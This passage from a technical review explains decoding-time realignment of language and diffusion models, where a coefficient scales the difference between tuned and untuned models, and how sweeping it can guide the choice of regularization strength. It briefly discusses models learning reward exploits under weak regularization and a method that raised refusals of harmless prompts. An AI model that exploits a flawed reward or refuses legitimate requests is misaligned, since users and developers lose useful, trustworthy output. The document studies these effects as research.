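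The equivalent for a realigned model is to apply the coefficient inside the tuned model's top-p set and leave the tuned weight unchanged outside it. With a top-p of 0.95, the stray token's share at λ = 5 falls from 99.9% to about 0.001%. However, the cut-off is abrupt, so two tokens with almost the same probability can get very different weights if one falls just inside the set and the other just outside.

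Capping the log-ratio avoids this. In the code above, the difference `lt - lu` becomes `clip(lt - lu, -c, c)`, where c is the cap. This works only if `lt` and `lu` are log-probabilities, not raw logits. With c = 2, the log-ratios of the three sensible words don't change, and the stray token gets 3% of the probability at λ = 5. With c = 1, it gets 0.06%.

The cap c has to shrink as the coefficient λ grows, since the largest possible boost over the tuned model is a factor of exp((λ − 1) × c). Capping also weakens some of the changes that training was meant to make. If training raised the probability of a refusal from 0.001 to 0.5, its log-ratio is 6.2, and a cap of 2 removes most of the extra push. Nor can a cap stop the effects of a flawed reward from adding up over hundreds of tokens, each with a small log-ratio. None of the experiments described so far used a cap, so its benefit for real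 text is unproven.

### Scaling at only some positions

If the decoder uses λ = 2 for a few tokens and λ = 1 for the rest, fewer errors can build up. Natural candidates for λ = 2 are the start of a reply and the points where no next token has a high probability.

Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested the effect of early tokens with AlignBeam, which mixes a small aligned model's predictions into the first few tokens of another model's reply. The other model then continues alone, and a language model judge picks the safest of three versions. On Llama-3.1-8B, mixing for the first three steps raised the refusal rate on harmful prompts by 61.9 percentage points. Mixing for more than six steps added only about 3.9 points.

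Scaling only the first few decoding steps doesn't always prevent a harmful answer. After six such steps, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer anyway, so Chawla and colleagues used 20 steps for that model. Limiting the number of steps also doesn't prevent excessive caution, as Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate for harmless prompts rose from 5.6% to 40.0% on one benchmark. Early scaling is also a poor fit for qualities that depend on the whole reply, such as correct reasoning or a consistent style.

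Gan and colleagues developed BlendIn, which acts only where the unaligned model is uncertain, meaning its top token has a probability below 0.4. At those positions, it averages the two models' probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model. This improved results for difficult model pairs by up to 50%. A simpler rule, which stopped all suggestions once they exceeded 15% of the tokens, made difficult pairs worse because it discarded good suggestions along with bad ones.

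Neither method's experiments use a coefficient above 1. Both methods average probabilities, so before any rescaling a token can't become more likely than it is under the model that favours it more. The stray token's probability would never exceed 0.0001. With extrapolation, uncertain positions could even be riskier, because unlikely tokens hold more of the probability there and a plausibility mask lets more of them through. Combining the two guards makes sense. The experiments in *LoopCD* (2026) include MTI, which does this by applying its contrast only at uncertain positions and using a mask at 0.1.

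### Choosing the coefficient under a limit

A fixed coefficient can be safe for one prompt and too large for another. One way to adapt the coefficient is to limit the KL divergence from the tuned model at each step and lower λ whenever the divergence exceeds that limit. With a limit of 0.31, the three-token example allows λ = 3. Adding the stray token reduces the largest allowed value to about 2.3. This rule lowers λ when the models' predictions suddenly diverge, but a flawed reward can still damage the text gradually, through small steps that each stay within the limit.

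Another approach sets a limit on harm and calculates how strongly to enforce it. In *Safe RLHF*-style training, one model scores helpfulness and another scores harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea at decoding time. It subtracts a weighted harm score from each reply's helpfulness score, and uses a small set of calibration prompts to find the lowest weight that keeps the average harm score within the limit. The paper also calls this weight λ, but it multiplies the harm score rather than a log-ratio.

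The search is easy: a program can repeatedly halve the range of possible weights because, in theory, average cost never rises as the weight increases. This guarantee holds for methods that choose between complete replies. Chittepu and colleagues call the search a heuristic when it is used for token-by-token decoding. In their tests with Llama-3.2-3B, choosing the best of several complete replies gave the best balance among the decoding methods. The token-by-token methods were less harmful, but their helpfulness scores from a reward model were lower than the SFT model's.

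To apply the idea to a realigned model, one could choose the largest coefficient that keeps the share of harmful or broken replies below a limit. It's better to test increasing values from 1 and stop at the first that exceeds the limit than to search by repeatedly halving the range, because the share may not change steadily with the coefficient. The test also needs enough replies, since even if none of 300 is broken, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

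The choice of evaluator also matters, because a limit on harm is hard to enforce with ratings that don't separate harm from overall quality. Chittepu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly changed with the weight, although scores from the separate reward and cost models changed clearly. GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models' scores, which suggests that its ratings mostly reflected overall quality.

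Even a well-measured limit applies only on average, and only to prompts like those in the calibration set. Chittepu and colleagues suggest resampling the calibration prompts many times and using a cautious value from the resulting range, which for a realigned model means one of the lower coefficients. Resampling accounts for chance in the choice of prompts, but it can't show how the model will behave on types of prompts missing from the set.

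## Using one trained model to choose the regularization for the next

Sweeping the coefficient λ on one tuned model can replace most of the training runs needed to choose a regularization strength, because decoding with λ from a model trained at strength β approximates training at β/λ. In most published comparisons, the approximation is good enough to show which strengths are worth training at. It is more reliable for regularization stronger than β, where λ is below 1, than for weaker regularization.

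### The procedure

A full version of the procedure that Liu and colleagues propose has five steps:

1. Train one model at a plausible β and keep the untuned checkpoint.
2. Generate replies to a set of validation prompts at several values of λ.
3. Score the replies with something other than the trained reward, and test any skill that alignment might damage.
4. Convert the best values of λ to β/λ and train new models only at those strengths.
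5. Compare the new models with the original on fresh prompts.

Values of λ that differ by a constant factor, such as 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, cover the range best.

The scores in step 3 have to come from something other than the trained reward, such as a judge model or human raters, because in theory the trained reward never falls as λ rises.

The last step needs fresh prompts because the best-scoring setting in a sweep usually scored well partly by luck. With 1,000 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If six settings were equally good and their errors independent, the one with the highest measured win rate would appear, on average, about two points better than it is.

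Suppose a developer wants to compare six regularization strengths: 0.2, 0.15, 0.1, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. A conventional sweep takes six training runs. With the procedure, the developer trains once at 0.1 and decodes at λ = 0.5, 0.67, 1, 2, 5 and 10. Retraining at one promising strength brings the total to two runs, which saves two thirds of the training runs, and retraining at two strengths saves half. If λ = 1 works best, no retraining is needed, which saves five sixths.

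The extra decoding takes little compute compared with training. Each of the five realigned settings needs two models, so the sweep over 1,000 validation prompts takes as much compute as 11,000 single-model replies instead of 6,000. One of the DPO runs by Liu and colleagues processed 20,000 batches of 64 preference pairs, or 1.28 million pairs.

### Summaries of a required length

The simplest test used the T5-small summarizer with the crude length reward, which gives credit only to summaries of 40 to 50 tokens. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on news summaries and then trained it at β = 0.1 with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They also trained separate models at other values of β to see whether the realigned versions behaved like them.

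As λ rose, both groups earned more reward, but their summaries beat the SFT model's less often when PaLM 2 judged them. The two groups' summaries also had similar length distributions, which is a stricter check than comparing average lengths.

The sweep therefore reproduced both the gain in reward and the harm from weak regularization. A developer who looked only at length would have chosen the weakest penalty. Also consulting a judge would have revealed the problem without the need to train another model. This is a favourable test, though, because the reward depends on one easily measured property, and rewards learned from human preferences are harder to imitate.

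### Summaries that people prefer

Liu and colleagues also tested a more realistic task using TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts and summaries. They fine-tuned T5-Large to write the summaries, trained another T5-Large as a reward model on human preferences, and tuned the summarizer with policy gradients at β = 0.1. They then decoded at the six coefficients from 0.5 to 10 and trained models at the matching strengths.

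For each of 1,000 test posts, PaLM 2 chose the better of two summaries shown in random order. Liu and colleagues compared every realigned and retrained model with both the SFT model and the original tuned model. They also compared each realigned model with its retrained counterpart.

Realigned models with coefficients above 1 outperformed the original tuned model, which suggested that regularization at β = 0.1 had kept the original too close to the SFT model. Retraining with weaker regularization confirmed this. The realigned and retrained models generally had similar win rates, even at coefficients above 1.

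#### The same β can be too strong or too weak

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with DPO, again at β = 0.1, and got the opposite result. Coefficients below 1 did better, so the DPO model needed more regularization.

The opposite advice makes sense because the effect of β depends on the training method. In the policy-gradient run, it depends on the scale of the reward model's scores, and in DPO it depends on when training stops. A β that works for one method is therefore a poor guide to the other, and a developer who changes the reward model or the length of training should repeat the sweep.

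Liu and colleagues describe the realigned models' performance as correlated with that of the retrained DPO models, which is a weaker claim than close agreement. Correlation may be enough for choosing β, since the sweep only has to rank the strengths roughly correctly.

#### Why another measure disagreed

On the policy-gradient models, Liu and colleagues also measured *pairwise accuracy*. Each test item has two existing summaries, one of which people preferred. A model gets the item right if it assigns the preferred summary a higher average log-probability per token. Realigned and retrained models had similar accuracy at small λ, but the difference grew with λ. Liu and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to the token-by-token approximation.

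Win rates can be close even as the accuracy gap widens, because win rate depends on what a model writes, while pairwise accuracy depends on how it scores text that someone else wrote. If the tokens of a 30-token summary have an average log-probability of −2, the model would write that exact summary about once in 10²⁶ attempts. Given two such summaries, two models can assign higher probability to different ones and still write equally good summaries of their own.

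Ranking existing text is also sensitive to small errors. If the preferred summary leads by 0.1 per token, an error of 0.02 in the difference between the two log-ratios doesn't change the ranking at λ = 1, but at λ = 10 the error grows to 0.2 and can reverse it.

Two models can also have similar win rates, such as both beating the SFT model on 70% of posts, and still write quite different summaries. The TL;DR results support using realigned text to compare regularization strengths, but not using a realigned model's probabilities in place of a retrained model's, for instance to rank candidate replies.

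### A choice that one benchmark could not settle

Liu and colleagues ran MT-Bench on the chat model Zephyr-7B at values of λ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2, with GPT-4 as the judge. The score at λ = 0.5 was nearly as high as the released model's score at λ = 1. They therefore guessed that a stronger regularization penalty would keep most of the chat quality while preserving more of the SFT model's skill at mathematics, which alignment training tends to reduce.

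They tested the guess by training a new model at β = 0.2. Its MT-Bench average was 7.23, compared with 7.37 for the released model. The benchmark has only 160 graded answers, so a difference of 0.14 could easily be due to chance. The table gives scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness.

| Test | SFT model | Tuned at β = 0.1 | Retrained at β = 0.2 |
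|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 57.42 | 62.03 | 61.77 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 82.23 | 84.36 | 84.04 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 61.42 | 61.07 | 61.79 |
| TruthfulQA | 43.58 | 57.45 | 54.72 |
| Winogrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 77.58 | 77.74 | 76.95 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 36.47 | 12.74 | 30.02 |
| Average | 59.78 | 59.23 | 61.55 |

The original training had lowered the model's GSM8K score by almost two thirds. Doubling β recovered nearly three quarters of that loss and kept about 80% of the gain on TruthfulQA. The average rose only because the mathematics score did, since the other five scores together fell slightly.

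MT-Bench scores alone would have supported leaving β unchanged. When a judge's scores are nearly flat over a range of coefficients, it makes sense to retrain near the lower end of that range, because the model then stays closer to the untuned one and probably keeps more of its other skills. Liu and colleagues report mathematics scores only for the SFT, original and retrained models. Running GSM8K on the realigned model as well would have tested their guess before they retrained.

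Doubling β for Zephyr raised its GSM8K score by 17 points, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that halving β for Qwen2.5-7B barely changed the scores. The size of β's effect evidently depends on the training recipe. If the first confirming run barely differs from the original model, further runs at other values of β will probably be wasted.

### The same rule for images

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and gradually removing it, typically over a few dozen steps. At each step, it predicts a Gaussian distribution over slightly cleaner versions of the image, rather than scores for a list of tokens. The distribution's mean μ is the model's best guess, and its variance σ² sets how much fresh randomness to add.

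In *DeRaDiff*, a team at the National University of Singapore worked out the geometric mixture of two such predictions. Let the untuned model predict mean μ₁ and variance σ₁², and the tuned model μ₂ and σ₂². For a single number x in the image, raising the two bell curves to the powers 1 − λ and λ and multiplying them gives a curve proportional to exp(−A/2), where

A = (1 − λ) × (x − μ₁)²/σ₁² + λ × (x − μ₂)²/σ₂².

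This is still a quadratic in x, so the result is another Gaussian as long as the coefficient of x² is positive. That coefficient is 1 divided by the new variance, and completing the square gives the new mean:

- 1/σ² = (1 − λ)/σ₁² + λ/σ₂²
- μ = σ² × [(1 − λ) × μ₁/σ₁² + λ × μ₂/σ₂²]

When the two variances are equal, the first line reduces to σ² = σ₁² and the second to

μ = μ₁ + λ × (μ₂ − μ₁).

This applies the scaling rule for logits to means instead. At every step, the program runs both models on the same noisy image, scales the difference between their means, and adds the usual noise.

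#### What goes wrong above 1

*DeRaDiff* warns that coefficients λ above 1 can produce an invalid covariance (the many-dimensional version of the variance) and degrade the images. The warning doesn't apply to the paper's main case, where the noise schedule fixes the variance at each step, so both models have the same variance and the mixture keeps it at every λ. Even if the tuned model's variance were 10% larger than the untuned model's, the mixture's variance would stay positive up to λ = 11.

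A better explanation is the one that applies to text. The update is exact for a single step, but applying it step by step does not reproduce the mixture of whole images. With equal variances, the factor that each step leaves out is

exp(λ × (λ − 1) × d²/2),

where d is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. The exponent is −d²/8 at λ = 0.5, d² at λ = 2 and 6d² at λ = 4. If d varies between the paths that lead to different images, the sampler gives some of those images the wrong probability, and the error grows quickly above 1. Extrapolation also enlarges any mistakes in the tuned model's means, and it can produce noisy images unlike those either model saw in training.

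### Six image models, each imitating the others

The Singapore team tuned Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), an open image generator, at six values of β: 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000, 8,000 and 10,000. They used a version of DPO for diffusion models whose β is on a different scale from the β used for text, so only the ratios matter here. They then used each model as the starting point for imitating the other five, which gave 15 pairs with λ below 1 and 15 with λ above 1.

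*DeRaDiff* reports tests on images generated for 500 prompts and scored with three automatic measures. PickScore and HPS v2 predict which images people prefer, and CLIP measures how well an image matches its prompt. The paper repeats the tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older and smaller model. The table shows the mean absolute difference it reports between the average scores of realigned and retrained models.

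| Model and measure | λ below 1 | λ above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL, PickScore | 0.000355 | 0.004903 |
| SDXL, HPS v2 | 0.000770 | 0.004041 |
| SDXL, CLIP | 0.001604 | 0.005014 |
| SD 1.5, PickScore | 0.000718 | 0.002255 |
| SD 1.5, HPS v2 | 0.001175 | 0.002386 |
| SD 1.5, CLIP | 0.001557 | 0.007215 |

Extrapolation errors were 2 to 14 times as large as interpolation errors on every measure. For SDXL's PickScore, the interpolation error (0.000355) is about a quarter of the standard deviation (0.001434), which looks like good agreement.

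That standard deviation is a lenient benchmark for the error, however. It matches the spread of the six retrained models' average scores, and most of that spread comes from the model at β = 500, which scored 0.2273. The other five scored between 0.2308 and 0.2314, with a standard deviation of only about 0.0002. Interpolation can only imitate a larger β than the starting model's, so the model at β = 500 was never a target in those 15 pairs. The targets' scores were so similar that a small error was easy to achieve.

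The results from the β = 2,000 model show the problem in detail.

| Target β | λ | PickScore, retrained | PickScore, realigned | HPS v2, retrained | HPS v2, realigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4 | 0.2273 | 0.2243 | 0.2869 | 0.2852 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.2314 | 0.2296 | 0.2919 | 0.2918 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.2313 | 0.2313 | 0.2921 | 0.2921 |
| 5,000 | 0.4 | 0.2311 | 0.2312 | 0.2916 | 0.2911 |
| 8,000 | 0.25 | 0.2312 | 0.2309 | 0.2910 | 0.2902 |
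| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.2308 | 0.2305 | 0.2903 | 0.2897 |

For the three interpolated targets, the realigned PickScores are off by about 0.0002 on average. Guessing that every target would score the same as the β = 2,000 model gives an average error of about 0.0003, so the sweep hardly improved on that guess.

At λ = 2, the realigned model's PickScore fell to 0.2296, which would have slightly misled a developer, because actual training at β = 1,000 gave 0.2314. The HPS v2 scores were almost identical. At λ = 4, both scores also fell with actual training, but by less than they did in the realigned model.

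Choosing β from the sweep would still have been sound. In the sweep, β = 2,000 does best on both measures and 500 is ruled out. The retrained models support the same choice, except that 1,000 scores 0.0001 higher than 2,000 on PickScore.

Realigned PickScores were too low by 0.0046 on average across all the extrapolated SDXL pairs, so nearly all the error was in one direction. But the realigned model in Zhu and colleagues' chat experiments scored much higher than the retrained one at λ = 2, so no standard correction for extrapolation would work in both cases.

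#### The saving in GPU time

One SDXL tuning run took about 336 GPU-hours, or a week on the team's two A100 GPUs. *DeRaDiff* calculates that training at one regularization strength instead of three, five or ten saves 67%, 80% or 90% of the compute, respectively. For six strengths, compute falls by 83%, from 2,016 GPU-hours to 336.

These figures leave out the confirming run. With one retraining, a six-value sweep takes 672 GPU-hours, a saving of 67%. A second retraining raises that to 1,008 GPU-hours and reduces the saving to 50%. These lower savings are the realistic ones for anyone who wants to release a single model, because the realigned version needs both models to generate each image.

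The team also outlines an automatic search, in which a program fits a smooth curve to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next λ to test. A grid search is usually enough when there is only one coefficient and scoring is quick. An automatic search makes more sense when each test requires human raters.

### Other evidence from image models

*Diffusion Blend* (Cheng, Doudi and colleagues, 2025) had already applied the same rule to diffusion models, using a continuous-time description of noise removal. Its analysis gives another reason, one that doesn't depend on the covariance, to expect problems at values above 1.

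A partly denoised image can still turn into many different final images. The exact correction for a reward r depends on the average of exp(r/β) over those final images. Cheng and colleagues replace that average with the exponential of the average r/β, which makes the correction proportional to λ. This resembles the error in the earlier two-token example, where the decoder cubed an average instead of averaging the cubes.

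The upper bound on the error grows with the standard deviation of exp(r/β) divided by its mean. Suppose a noisy image can lead to two equally likely final images whose rewards differ by 0.1. The ratio is then 0.24 at β = 0.2, 0.46 at β = 0.1 and 0.96 at β = 0.025. Weaker regularization, meaning a smaller β, therefore loosens the bound, especially early in the process, when the final image is still uncertain. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound.

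Cheng and colleagues tested the rule on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which they tuned at β = 0.1 to match images to their prompts. On 1,000 test prompts, the average reward of the realigned model closely followed that of models retrained at other strengths. For some prompts where the retrained model got an object's colour wrong, the realigned model got it right with a coefficient above 1.

The conditions favoured agreement. The experiment used only 25 prompts about coloured objects, partly because reinforcement learning converges reliably on such a small set, and the theory assumes convergence. It also compared the models using the training reward, which can keep rising while the images get worse. The results support the β/λ relationship when training works well, but they don't show that a sweep would find the best-looking images.

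*Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance* (Jin, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) checks the relationship in a case simple enough to calculate. The model generated single numbers in two clusters, 70% of them around −2.5 and 30% around 2.5, and the reward was a tenth of the number. With β = 0.3, the formula predicts that the upper cluster's share will rise from 30% to about 70% at λ = 1 and 93% at λ = 2. The samples closely matched the predicted distributions at the coefficients tested.

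Jin and colleagues did not retrain models at other regularization strengths in their experiments with real images, so the results show what a sweep of λ can reveal but not how well it predicts training. In one experiment, they used a model tuned to draw legible text. Raising λ from 1 to 2.8 increased text accuracy from 88.6% to 93.0% but lowered an aesthetic score from 5.20 to 5.00. Lowering λ to 0.4 raised the aesthetic score to 5.28 but cut accuracy to 78.5%. No value of λ is best for both, so the developer has to decide how much appearance to give up for legibility.

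In another test, with a model tuned to make images that compress poorly, the compression measure rose from 1.35 at λ = 1 to 1.43 at λ = 1.6, then fell to 1.37 at λ = 3. If the measure tracks the trained reward, the exact mixture would not show this decline. A peak in a sweep may therefore come from the sampler, in which case it is not evidence about the best β for training.

Jin and colleagues also note that the optimum for GRPO does not have the form the theory requires. For models tuned with GRPO, a sweep can still find a useful coefficient, but β/λ is only a rough guide to the regularization for the next run.

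### Training weakly and interpolating back

Interpolation is more accurate than extrapolation, so one option is to train with a small β and use λ below 1 to approximate any stronger regularization. This would have no drawback if training with that β reached the ideal distribution, but in practice a weak penalty makes the model more likely to learn to exploit the reward.

*DeRaDiff* presents interpolation as a way to undo such damage. The team took three SDXL models they judged to be reward-hacked and used each to imitate a healthy model at β = 2,000. They measured success with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the visual features of two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike.

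| Starting β | λ | FID from healthy model, before | FID from healthy model, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.125 | 72.98 | 50.71 |
| 500 | 0.25 | 61.61 | 47.13 |
| 750 | 0.375 | 50.04 | 48.43 |

The distance fell by 31% and 24% for the two worst models but remained far from zero. Part of the remaining distance is due to the sample size, because FID overestimates distance on small samples and the comparison used only 1,000 prompts. Comparing two batches from the healthy model, generated with different random seeds, would have shown what score to expect when there is no real difference. Without that control, it is unclear whether the recovery was partial or nearly complete.

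The table also has no result for the untuned model. At λ = 0.125, the untuned model has seven eighths of the weight, so the improvement could come mostly from diluting the damaged model. If untuned SDXL were just as close to the healthy model, interpolation would have removed the damage without keeping anything useful from training.

The PickScore results are more encouraging. The model at β = 500 scored 0.0035 to 0.0041 below the five healthier models. Using interpolation to imitate each of them brought its average score within 0.0011 of theirs, closing at least two thirds of the gap. But the team warns that matching scores don't guarantee similar-looking images.

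Interpolation can repair some problems but not others. Suppose, for example, that a weakly regularized model learns an exploit that the untuned model almost never produces.

| Kind of reply | Untuned | Tuned with a weak penalty | Mixture at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | 90% | 1% | 74% |
| Good | 10% | 1% | 25% |
| Exploit | 0.0001% | 98% | 0.8% |

Interpolation nearly removes the exploit, but good replies reach only 25%. Once the model produced little except the exploit, it had few chances to learn the difference between good and mediocre replies. A model trained with twice the penalty that never found the exploit could have kept learning that difference, and most of its replies might have been good. A sweep from the damaged model would then make the stronger penalty look worse than it is.

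Interpolation works less well against an exploit that the untuned model produces fairly often, such as copying the prompt or padding an answer. If 5% of the untuned model's replies were exploits and 85% were mediocre, the same mixture would produce exploits 64% of the time.

Training somewhat below the best guess for β is therefore safer than training with almost no penalty. If the best guess is 0.1, the developer can train at 0.05 and test strengths from 0.05 to 0.2 by lowering the coefficient from 1 to 0.25. Before starting the sweep, the developer should read the tuned model's replies with the highest log-ratios. If they show an exploit, a model retrained at a higher β is a better starting point than the damaged model with a small coefficient.

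## Moving the difference to a larger model, and combining several objectives

A decoder can add the log-ratio from one pair of models to the scores of a larger untuned model, or add up the log-ratios of several tuned models. Both extensions can use a coefficient, but the right value is harder to predict.

### Adding a small pair's difference to a large model

In emulated fine-tuning, Mitchell and colleagues compute the log-ratio with a small pair of models and add it to the log-probabilities of a large untuned model. For example, they add the difference between the chat and base versions of Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-70B. With a coefficient, the rule is

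new scores = large untuned + λ × (small tuned − small untuned).

Mitchell and colleagues use no coefficient, which is equivalent to λ = 1. When the difference is added to the same untuned model it was computed from, that model cancels out at λ = 1, leaving the tuned model. When the difference is added to a larger untuned model, the two untuned models don't cancel, and the distribution at λ = 1 matches no existing tuned model. It only estimates what tuning the large model would produce, and another value of λ may give a better estimate.

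One of their illustrations uses the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model outputs a place, but the wrong city. The large untuned model gives the right city a higher probability than the wrong one, but may output a year instead. The probabilities below are invented to show the coefficient's effect in such a case.

| Model | Year | Right city | Wrong city |
|---|---|---|---|
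| Small untuned | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Small tuned | 4% | 36% | 60% |
| Large untuned (λ = 0) | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Combined, λ = 0.5 | 21% | 59% | 19% |
| Combined, λ = 1 | 7% | 66% | 27% |
| Combined, λ = 2 | 0.5% | 59% | 41% |
| Combined, λ = 3 | 0.03% | 46% | 54% |

Tuning made the small model much less likely to answer with a year, but it also raised the probability of the wrong city more than that of the right one. Up to a coefficient of about 1, the large model mostly becomes more likely to answer with a place. Beyond that, it mostly shifts toward the wrong city, repeating the small model's error. The best coefficient depends on the size of such errors, so it has to be measured.

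#### What the theory predicts at λ = 1

If training had made the small model optimal for a reward r at strength β, the log-ratio of a whole response would equal r/β minus a constant. Adding λ times this log-ratio to the large model's log-probability would then give the optimal result of training the large model on the same reward at strength β/λ, which is β when λ = 1.

Decoding one token at a time breaks this match even when the small model is ideal, because a token's log-ratio depends on how well the small model would continue from it. Suppose a reply can start with a quick guess or a careful calculation, and both untuned models choose each half the time. A guess is right 30% of the time with either model, while a calculation is right 10% of the time with the small model and 80% with the large one. Suppose also that ideal training multiplies the odds of a correct reply by nine.

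For the small model, the average factor is 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 = 3.4 after a guess and 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 = 1.8 after starting the calculation. The tuned small model therefore calculates 35% of the time, and adding its log-ratio at λ = 1 makes the large model do the same. Training the large model directly would make it calculate 69% of the time, because its own factor for the calculation is 7.4. Raising λ to 2 widens the gap by lowering the share to 22%.

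The difference from a small tuned and untuned pair is more likely to transfer well to a larger model if it concerns tone, format or refusals, which models of both sizes can manage. Transfer is riskier when training taught the small model to avoid things that only a small model does badly.

### Tests of the coefficient

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) applied the same rule in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* and called it proxy-tuning. They used the Llama-2-7B base and chat models to steer the 13B and 70B base models. They set λ = 1 in most experiments but varied it from 0.2 to 2.0 on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. They do not state which of the two larger models they used for this test.

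As the coefficient rose, the share of truthful answers kept increasing, but the share of informative ones peaked at 0.4. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that a little tuning helps the model address the question, while too much makes it decline to answer. An answer such as "I have no comment" counts as truthful but not informative on this benchmark, so some of the rise in truthfulness at high coefficients may come from refusals.

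At λ = 1, refusals explain little of the advantage over a directly tuned model:

| Llama-2-70B | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 60.0% | 93.6% | 53.9% |
| With the 7B pair's difference, λ = 1 | 92.3% | 92.8% | 85.1% |
| Tuned directly (chat version) | 85.8% | 93.8% | 79.6% |

The combined model gave truthful answers 6.5 percentage points more often than the directly tuned model, and 5.5 of those points came from answers that were also informative.

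In the coefficient test, the small tuned model received a system message telling it to be honest and not to share false information, but the untuned models did not. The coefficient therefore scaled the effects of both the message and the training, and the test can't separate their contributions to the gain in truthfulness.

*Cross-model Control* (2024) offers more direct evidence that the best value depends on the small model's training. It trains a small "delta model" to adjust the predictions of larger models and scales the adjustment by a strength coefficient. A coefficient of 1 worked best for a normally trained delta model. For an undertrained one, raising the coefficient from 1 to 2 increased the win rate from 54 to 64. For an overtrained one, lowering it from 1 to 0.75 increased the win rate from 48 to 64. So if a small pair's difference performs poorly at λ = 1, it makes sense to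 try other values before retraining the small model.

Coefficients from different papers are not always comparable, because the same sum can also be written as

small tuned + (large untuned − small untuned).

A coefficient on this bracket scales what the larger model adds, not what tuning adds. The two choices give the same result only when the coefficient is 1. At 0.5, scaling this bracket gives a small tuned model with half the benefit of size, while scaling the tuning difference gives a large model with half the tuning. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) weights this kind of difference by 0.8 while training the small model, and warns that too large a weight can make the small model depend on the large model's guidance and absorb its noise.

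### How much a small pair can transfer

Liu, Han and colleagues report that the 7B pair closed 88% of the gap between the 70B base and chat models, averaged over five measures. This average overstates the benefit because the base model could barely follow instructions, so following them at even a basic level closes much of the gap. On grade-school mathematics, the untuned 70B model solved 9.6% of problems, the combined model 32.0% and the 70B chat model 51.8%. The 7B chat model alone solved 23.0%, so adding the large model gained 9 of the 29 points between the two chat models.

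Mitchell and colleagues found a similar split between knowledge and skill. In three model families, the combination achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy that comes from replacing a small tuned model with a large one. Helpfulness improved less and depended more on tuning a large model directly.

For reasoning, results depend on the size of the tuned and untuned pair. In *RAST*, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) took the changes that reinforcement learning made to smaller Qwen2.5 models and added them to the 32B base model at λ = 1. The last column gives the total number of weights in the models run for each token.

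| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Weights, in billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B untuned | 68.6% | 3.3% | 32 |
| With the 1.5B pair | 73.7% | 12.5% | 35 |
| With the 7B pair | 79.0% | 16.4% | 46 |
| With the 14B pair | 80.7% | 18.3% | 60 |
| 32B trained directly | 81.3% | 27.6% | 32 |

The 14B pair closed almost the whole gap on MATH-500, but only 62% of it on the harder AIME problems. Using the pair also nearly doubled the number of weights in use, so training the large model directly may be cheaper over time for a model that serves many users. The 1.5B pair was also at a disadvantage because the prompt did not match the one used to train it. Ouyang and colleagues kept λ at 1 in all their experiments, so another value might have closed more of the gap.

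*ProxyThinker* (Xiao, Koo and colleagues, 2025) scaled the difference by 0.5 by default for models that reason about images. With VL-Rethinker-7B as the small tuned model, the 72B base model gained an average of 2.2 points over five benchmarks. Training a 72B model directly with the VL-Rethinker recipe gained 4.9 points. The choice of small model also mattered, and a pair that helps one large model can hurt another in the same family. OpenVLThinker-7B raised the 32B model's score on the MathVision benchmark from 38.4% to 40.8%, but lowered the 72B model's score from 38.1% to 36.2%.

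A narrower behaviour can transfer from a smaller pair of models. *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* (2025) adjusts how much a 72B model relies on the text in its prompt rather than what it learned in training. Proxy models with 0.5B weights had a slight effect, but 3B models worked as well as 7B ones.

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes the need for a shared vocabulary by converting every model's predictions into predictions of the next byte. It used a tuned and untuned pair of 1B OLMo 2 models to steer Llama-3.1-8B, and the steered model consistently outperformed both the untuned 8B model and the tuned 1B model. The pair no longer has to come from the large model's family, but the decoder is more complicated.

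### Letting the small model draft

Each token needs one pass through the large model and one through each of the two small ones. When Liu, Han and colleagues ran the models one after another, decoding took 2.3 to 2.5 times as long as with a directly tuned model at 13B, and 1.4 to 1.6 times as long at 70B, where the small models add relatively little time.

Speculative decoding can reduce the time further. Mitchell and colleagues let the small tuned model draft a block of tokens. The large and small untuned models then each score the block in a single pass. At every position, the program draws a token from the combined probabilities, using the same random numbers as the draft, and it keeps the draft up to the first token that differs.

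With Llama-2-7B-chat and the 70B base model, blocks of eight tokens raised the speed nearly 2.5 times, from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second, on questions from a Reddit forum. On prompts from Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, the speed rose from 6.0 to 13.8. Blocks of 16 were slower than blocks of eight because more of each draft went unused.

The saving is large because most drafted tokens are accepted. In one example about the calories in cauliflower, the small tuned model and the combination agreed on nearly every word but differed on the number of calories.

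Mitchell and colleagues measured the speed-up only at λ = 1, and it will probably be smaller at other values. At λ = 1, the combined scores equal the small tuned model's scores plus the difference between the two untuned models, so the draft is exactly right wherever the untuned models agree. At λ = 2, the rule adds the tuning difference again, so the draft can be wrong even where they agree.

### A coefficient for each objective

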